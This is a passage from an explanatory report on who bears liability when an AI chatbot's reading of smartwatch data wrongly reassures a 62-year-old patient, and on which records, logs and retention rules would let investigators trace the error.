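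Suppose the 62-year-old shows the doctor a message that blames poor sleep and leaves out the irregular-pulse flag. The doctor is responsible for what they do after reading the message, but not for the message itself. A reasonable doctor would ask about symptoms and look at the watch's own alerts. Expecting the doctor to audit the chatbot's reasoning would be far too much, and an audit would tell them less than an ECG. If the patient does mention the flag, the doctor can't ignore it just because a chatbot played it down.

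If the wearer never sees a doctor because the message reassured them, the company is the obvious party to hold responsible. Under the EU Directive, a court could reduce the compensation if the wearer was also at fault, for instance by ignoring a clear instruction to seek help. In the United States, the outcome would depend largely on whether the court treated the chatbot as a product and on what the company had promised.

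Xie and colleagues propose that clinics record which platform produced an account, when, and from what data, and check it more thoroughly when the stakes are higher. Advice to stop a medicine would need much more checking than a list of questions for the appointment. They also want vendors to have clear duties. Nobody has tested the framework yet, and the extra paperwork could take up much of a short appointment. For the 62-year-old, a screenshot in the medical record might be enough.

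### Records that allow an investigation

An investigator who can't explain a model can still learn a lot about a wrong prediction if someone kept the right records.

| Record | What an investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|
| The exact versions of the model, its hidden instructions and the software that prepared the data | Whether the company tested this combination, and whether an update changed the result |
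| The data the model received, and the raw recording behind them | Whether the reading was accurate, and whether the output matched it |
| The output as the user saw it, with any warnings | Whether the company disclosed a problem such as a loose strap |
| What the user did, when, and any reason they noted | Whether the doctor followed the output, overrode it or never opened it |
| Later findings, such as an ECG | Whether the prediction was right |

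With the first two records, the company can rerun the case. If the language model reassures the 62-year-old in 95 of 100 reruns, the fault is systematic, and a modest test could have caught it. If it does so in only three, the fault is much harder to find before release, and the company looks less careless. The investigator can then restore a missing flag or remove the sleep figures to find out what the reassurance depended on.

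The last two records matter most for the doctor. A note such as "patient was digging, strap loose, ECG booked for Tuesday" shows that the decision was reasonable even if the flag turns out to be right. The doctor has to write it at the time, because people can easily invent good reasons once they know the outcome.

Such records are often incomplete. A watch may keep daily figures but discard the raw pulse wave, which takes up storage and reveals a lot about the wearer. A foundation model's developer may retire the version that made the prediction, and then nobody outside the company can rerun it. Regular audits would catch some problems before anyone sues. Physicians Practice (2026) reports that the AMA will push for audits of AI tools used in clinical review, including after significant changes to a model. The AMA also wants standards for explainability in decision support, so it isn't treating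 audits as a complete substitute for explanation.

The law may let companies delete evidence too soon. The AI Act will require high-risk systems to log events automatically, but companies and hospitals generally have to keep the logs for only six months. Under the Product Liability Directive, a patient has three years to bring a claim from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was responsible. A company that has deleted its logs can't disclose them, so the presumption for withheld evidence may not apply. The patient could still rely on the presumption for excessive difficulty, but would have to show, without the records that would best reveal a defect, that one was likely. Keeping the logs for as long as a patient can sue would solve most of this problem.
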